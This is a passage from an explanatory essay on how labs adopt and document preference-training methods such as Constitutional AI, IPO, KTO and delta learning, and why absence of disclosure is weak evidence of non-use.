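Anthropic released the HH-RLHF comparisons and described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives feedback on its own answers. In an example reproduced in Sharma's slides, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app. The model is then prompted to say what is harmful about its answer, and it rewrites the answer as a refusal. Models can similarly judge answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. This documents Anthropic's methods in 2022 and doesn't establish how the company trains current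 versions of Claude.

Google's researchers wrote a good part of the literature on offline losses, including SLiC-HF, Tang and colleagues' general formula, and IPO, one of the best-known variants. These papers use small models or toy problems, and they don't say whether Google used any of the losses for Gemini, its main family of models. Daniel Guo, who co-wrote the IPO paper, also worked on a DeepMind study that found online training better than offline training, which uses stored answers. That study came out within about half a year of the IPO paper and provides some of the best evidence against offline training.

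Scialom says that nobody had published the details behind ChatGPT, GPT's instruction-following models or Claude, so his team had to "reinvent the wheel". He says they didn't know how many annotations to buy, which algorithm to use or how often to retrain. This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, whose InstructGPT paper answers the first two questions for its 2022 models. But Meta couldn't look up whether ten or a hundred times as many labels would keep improving a model. Scialom said in 2024 that the gains had not levelled off.

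The rest of what outsiders say about closed labs is hearsay. Lambert's statement that the leading labs train reward models separately rests on private conversations. Lambert and Timbers write that the closed recipes of 2024 used many stages of RLHF, but they give no source for any one lab. Lambert also writes in Interconnects that, from what he has heard, OpenAI's post-training team under John Schulman picks a domain and gets the data, and the model improves. If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff spent their effort where Lambert thinks it belongs, but his account doesn't cover which loss function they used.

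### Why silence is weak evidence

When a lab doesn't mention a DPO variant, it may never have tried it, may have tried it and dropped it, or may be using it without saying so. The more a lab normally discloses about its training, the more strongly an omission suggests that it doesn't use the variant.

| Share of its methods that the lab names | Chance that it uses a variant, after the report |
|---|---|
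| 80% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% |
| None | 30% |

If a lab names most of its methods, its failure to mention one is real evidence that it did not use that method, which is not true of a lab that names none. KTO's absence from the detailed reports of Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft is therefore much stronger evidence against its use than its absence from the announcement of o1.

Even developers that publish a lot leave things out, as Apple did when it announced its 2024 models and Mistral did with the teacher of the Ministral models. Unsuccessful tests are especially likely to go unreported. The Tülu 3 team did publish its disappointing SimPO runs, so outsiders know that a serious developer tried the method and chose something else.

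Scialom's interview suggests that many ideas are never tested. He says that researchers struggle to tell which of the many preliminary results will hold at scale, and wonders whether the field is losing "some gems" because there is so much research. He was discussing new number formats for training, not DPO variants, but 170 works on a single method present the same difficulty.

### Influence that leaves no citation

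Delta learning is the clearest case of an idea that researchers brought with them to a new project. Scott Geng, lead author of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explains with Lambert in *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) how it reached Olmo 3. The Tülu 3 recipe had collected answers from 22 strong models and used GPT-4o to judge them. Geng instead used two small models and no judge, and assumed that the larger model had written the better answer. For Olmo 3, the team kept the judge but made sure the pool included weak models, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. It also added pairs labelled by model size.

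Several problems came up that the research had not covered:

- The trained model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.
- It did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to make more things up in use, which the team traced to a bias towards longer or shorter answers.
- One SFT model scored below another, yet was far better than the other once both had been through DPO.
- Technical faults appeared only at larger scale, and the fixes included changes to how the GPUs communicate.

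The third problem matters for the variants because papers on new losses nearly always start from a fixed SFT model, whereas in a lab other people are changing the SFT model at the same time. According to Interconnects, Apple had also found that the best SFT model did not lead to the best model after RLHF. A loss that outperforms others on one SFT model may do worse than them on the next version.

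Geng and Lambert had a paper to point to, so the influence is visible in this case. It would be much harder to see if a researcher had joined a closed lab and brought the same idea along. Researchers do move between organizations. Scialom recalls, for example, that Guillaume Lample, the last author of the paper on Meta's first Llama model, went on to found Mistral. Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI when Patel interviewed him in May 2024, had earlier helped invent PPO. Several researchers who developed DPO variants interned at Alibaba or LG. These people could have brought knowledge with them, but there is no record of any of them bringing a particular variant.

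It can also be a mistake to infer influence from similar methods. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used preference data much like Olmo 3's. Geng and Lambert say that SmolLM3 "converged" to this setup, which could mean that its developers had read the work on delta learning or that they found the same thing independently.

Shared code is easier to trace, but an engineer can use it without mentioning it. By December 2023, anyone could try IPO in an afternoon with Hugging Face's TRL library or the code from DPO's inventors. Conservative DPO is unusual because it can be traced from Mitchell's one-page note into common libraries, and in 2026 HTX and Mistral credited him when they used it on Phoenix-VL. Shared code within a lab can also discourage the use of DPO. Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* points out that reinforcement learning on a chat model ideally uses the same infrastructure as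 the large runs that produce reasoning models. A separate DPO stage is one more thing to maintain.

The influence of failed ideas is the hardest to document, because people seldom record the tests they decide not to run. Sharma's comparison of three losses and the Tülu 3 team's SimPO runs could each have saved another developer weeks of work, but neither Scialom nor Lambert names an experiment he skipped because someone else had published a failure.
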